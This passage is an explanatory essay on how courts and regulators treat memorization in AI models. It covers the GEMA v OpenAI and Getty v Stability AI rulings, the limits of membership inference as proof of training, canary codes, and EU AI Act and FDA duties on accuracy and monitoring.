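The Munich case, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerned nine German song lyrics. GEMA, a society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over two of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and it had answered without searching the web. The answers contained errors, but the court found the lyrics clearly recognisable.

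OpenAI argued that most of the answers were hallucinations and that the lawyers had provoked them. To show that a user can make a chatbot produce almost any text, it submitted a prompt with 13 riddles whose answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA, because GEMA's much simpler questions hadn't steered the model in this way. The court also ruled out chance as an explanation, given the length and complexity of the lyrics.

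That reasoning is convincing for long passages, but it would have been stronger with a control, as in the matched-comparison test. GEMA could have asked the chatbot for the lyrics of songs released after the models were trained, to show that it can't produce recognisable lyrics without having been trained on them. A control would have mattered most for "Männer" and "36 Grad", since OpenAI said the chatbot had returned only fragments of them.

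Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, with technical help if necessary. The court held that the weights meet this definition even if nobody can identify which part holds a particular song. It compared them to MP3 files, which discard some of the sound, and to a type of JPEG file that scatters an image's information. The exception for text and data mining allows copies made to prepare the training data, but the court held that it doesn't cover copies that remain in the model.

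The court added that, where the training data are unknown, researchers can detect memorization from the probability a model assigns to its output. This is much weaker evidence, because a model also assigns high probability to predictable text that wasn't in its training data. The court's remark didn't affect the result, since both sides agreed on the training data.

In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty had accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and had dropped its claims about training and outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. Its remaining claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the UK.

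Getty argued that it had to show only that Stability AI would have infringed copyright by making the weights in the UK, not that the weights contained a reproduction of any photo. The judge rejected this because an infringing copy must be a copy (Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). On the evidence, the weights had never stored Getty's works (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

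The London ruling is therefore weak evidence that image models don't memorize training images. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* mentions that researchers have extracted such images from Stable Diffusion, but Getty's legal argument didn't need that evidence. An English court might reach a different conclusion if it saw a model reproduce a claimant's photo.

Neither ruling is final. OpenAI's case went to the Munich Higher Regional Court and is listed as pending there (Hogan Lovells, *GEMA v. OpenAI*). The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal (Mondaq, *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*), and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). Even if Getty wins, the effect might be limited. Only the downloadable version of the model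 enters the UK, while the web version runs on servers abroad (Taylor Wessing, 2026), so Stability AI could presumably avoid liability by offering only the web version.

In July 2026 the Munich court applied its earlier reasoning to music, ruling that the generator Suno must pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The court heard research on extracting training data and again found copies inside the model, this time of six songs (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026).

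US courts had not ruled on the question by the summer of 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about books, the judge considered memorization only as a possible threat to book sales and found little proof of it, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

### Copies as a matter of probability

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, the law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper discuss how US law might treat a model that only sometimes reproduces a work. They predict that courts will find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases but was not working for any client as of July 2026.

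If a model contains a copy of a copyrighted work, making the model or downloading it to a company's server infringes copyright unless a defence such as fair use applies, even if no user ever asks for the work. If the model contains only information that could help to produce the work, an output may infringe but the model probably doesn't.

The prediction fits the Munich case, where simple questions were enough, but "straightforward" is hard to define. Llama 1 13B had at least a 35.8% chance of producing a near-copy of one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, so ten attempts would produce at least one about 99% of the time. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would in practice never appear, even though statistical tests can show that the model memorized it. Courts would have to draw a line between these cases and decide how much of the original text a user may supply in the prompt.

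The decoding method matters too, so the same weights could seem to contain a copy in one product and not in another. Lemley and Cooper think the functional test is the most likely outcome under current law, but they find it unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law.

### Proving that a model trained on a work

Because of OpenAI's position on the training data, GEMA did not have to take on the difficult task of proving what the model was trained on. Jie Zhang, Debeshee Das, Gautam Kamath and Florian Tramèr argue against using membership inference to prove this when a company doesn't say what it trained on (*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, 2024).

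A convincing proof that a model was trained on a work has to show that the attack would rarely give a positive result for a model that wasn't. Measuring this false-positive rate directly would require training similar models without the work, and an outsider has neither the data nor the computing power. The usual substitute is to run the attack on other texts that can't have been in the training data, but these differ from the work in date, style or subject. The same kind of difference let blind baselines, which ignore the model entirely, identify training texts in membership-inference benchmarks.

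Suppose a novelist's attack flags a book from 2015 as training data, and flags only 1% of novels published after the model was trained. That 1% may understate the false-positive rate for the older book, because reviews, summaries and quotations may have made it easier to predict even if the book itself was never in the training set. The true rate for such books could be 20%, and the novelist has no way to check. Reweighting the newer novels doesn't solve this, because it relies on assumptions that an outsider can't verify and estimates average memorization over many records, not the risk of a false accusation for one book.

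Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr accept randomly chosen canaries as evidence that a model was trained on particular data. Before publishing a web page, its owner could draw one code at random from a list of 10,000 and put it on the page. After a model's release, the owner would compare the model's loss on all 10,000 codes. If the model wasn't trained on the page, the published code has only a 0.1% chance of being among the ten with the lowest loss. Distribution shift can't explain such a low loss, because the published code was drawn at random from the same list as the others.

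The owner has to plant the code before training and be able to prove that it was chosen at random, for example by depositing a record of the choice with a third party. A negative result proves little, since the developer may have filtered out the code or the model may not have memorized it. The method cannot be used for works that were already online without a code.

The four researchers also accept the extraction of long passages as evidence of training, because a model could hardly produce them by chance. GEMA used essentially this method, although it needed to prove memorization rather than training.

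The EDPB cites the paper in a footnote about attacks that infer information from models. The EDPB's position is compatible with the paper's, because a regulator may reasonably worry that an attack could work, while a claimant has to show that it worked in a particular case.

An English civil court asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, while German judges must be convinced of it, though not beyond all conceivable doubt. Before relying on membership inference, a court would need another reason to think that the company had probably used the work, such as its presence on many websites. Most of the passages that the attack by Hayes and colleagues rated most likely to be in the training data were in it, which can seem to meet the English standard, but so were half of all the candidates in that test. The same evidence would mean little if only 1% had been. Ordering the company to disclose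 its training data would usually be more reliable than any attack.

### Duties on accuracy and monitoring

Rules on distribution shift mostly require testing and monitoring, without setting a minimum accuracy. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article also covers privacy attacks by requiring protection, where appropriate, against attacks on confidentiality.

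Articles 10 and 72 deal with shift more directly. Under Article 10, data must reflect the places and circumstances in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. This rule could have exposed the problem with a pneumonia detector trained at one hospital and sold to another. Article 72 requires developers to keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after its release.

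These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI-enabled medical devices before they go on sale. Its December 2024 guidance explains how a manufacturer can get certain later changes authorised in advance, such as retraining on data from new hospitals. The manufacturer has to describe the changes, how it will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. This makes it easier to respond to a distribution shift only if the manufacturer foresaw it.

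Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 covers a medical device's whole life and includes advice on monitoring for performance drift. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how best to detect and manage it in real use. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, and US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from device regulation.

Manufacturers are legally required to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as some malfunctions, but a gradual loss of accuracy may never produce such an event. For the veterans' risk score, the share of high-risk patients who died or went to hospital fell by four percentage points over several years, and no one could have detected the decline from a single patient's record.

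A developer can measure a model's accuracy at the hospitals where it has been tested, but no test can prove that the model will be accurate under every future shift. A regulator can realistically require labelled results from each new type of site, followed by regular checks of the model's predictions against outcomes. Those checks need enough cases to be informative, so small hospitals may have to pool their results.
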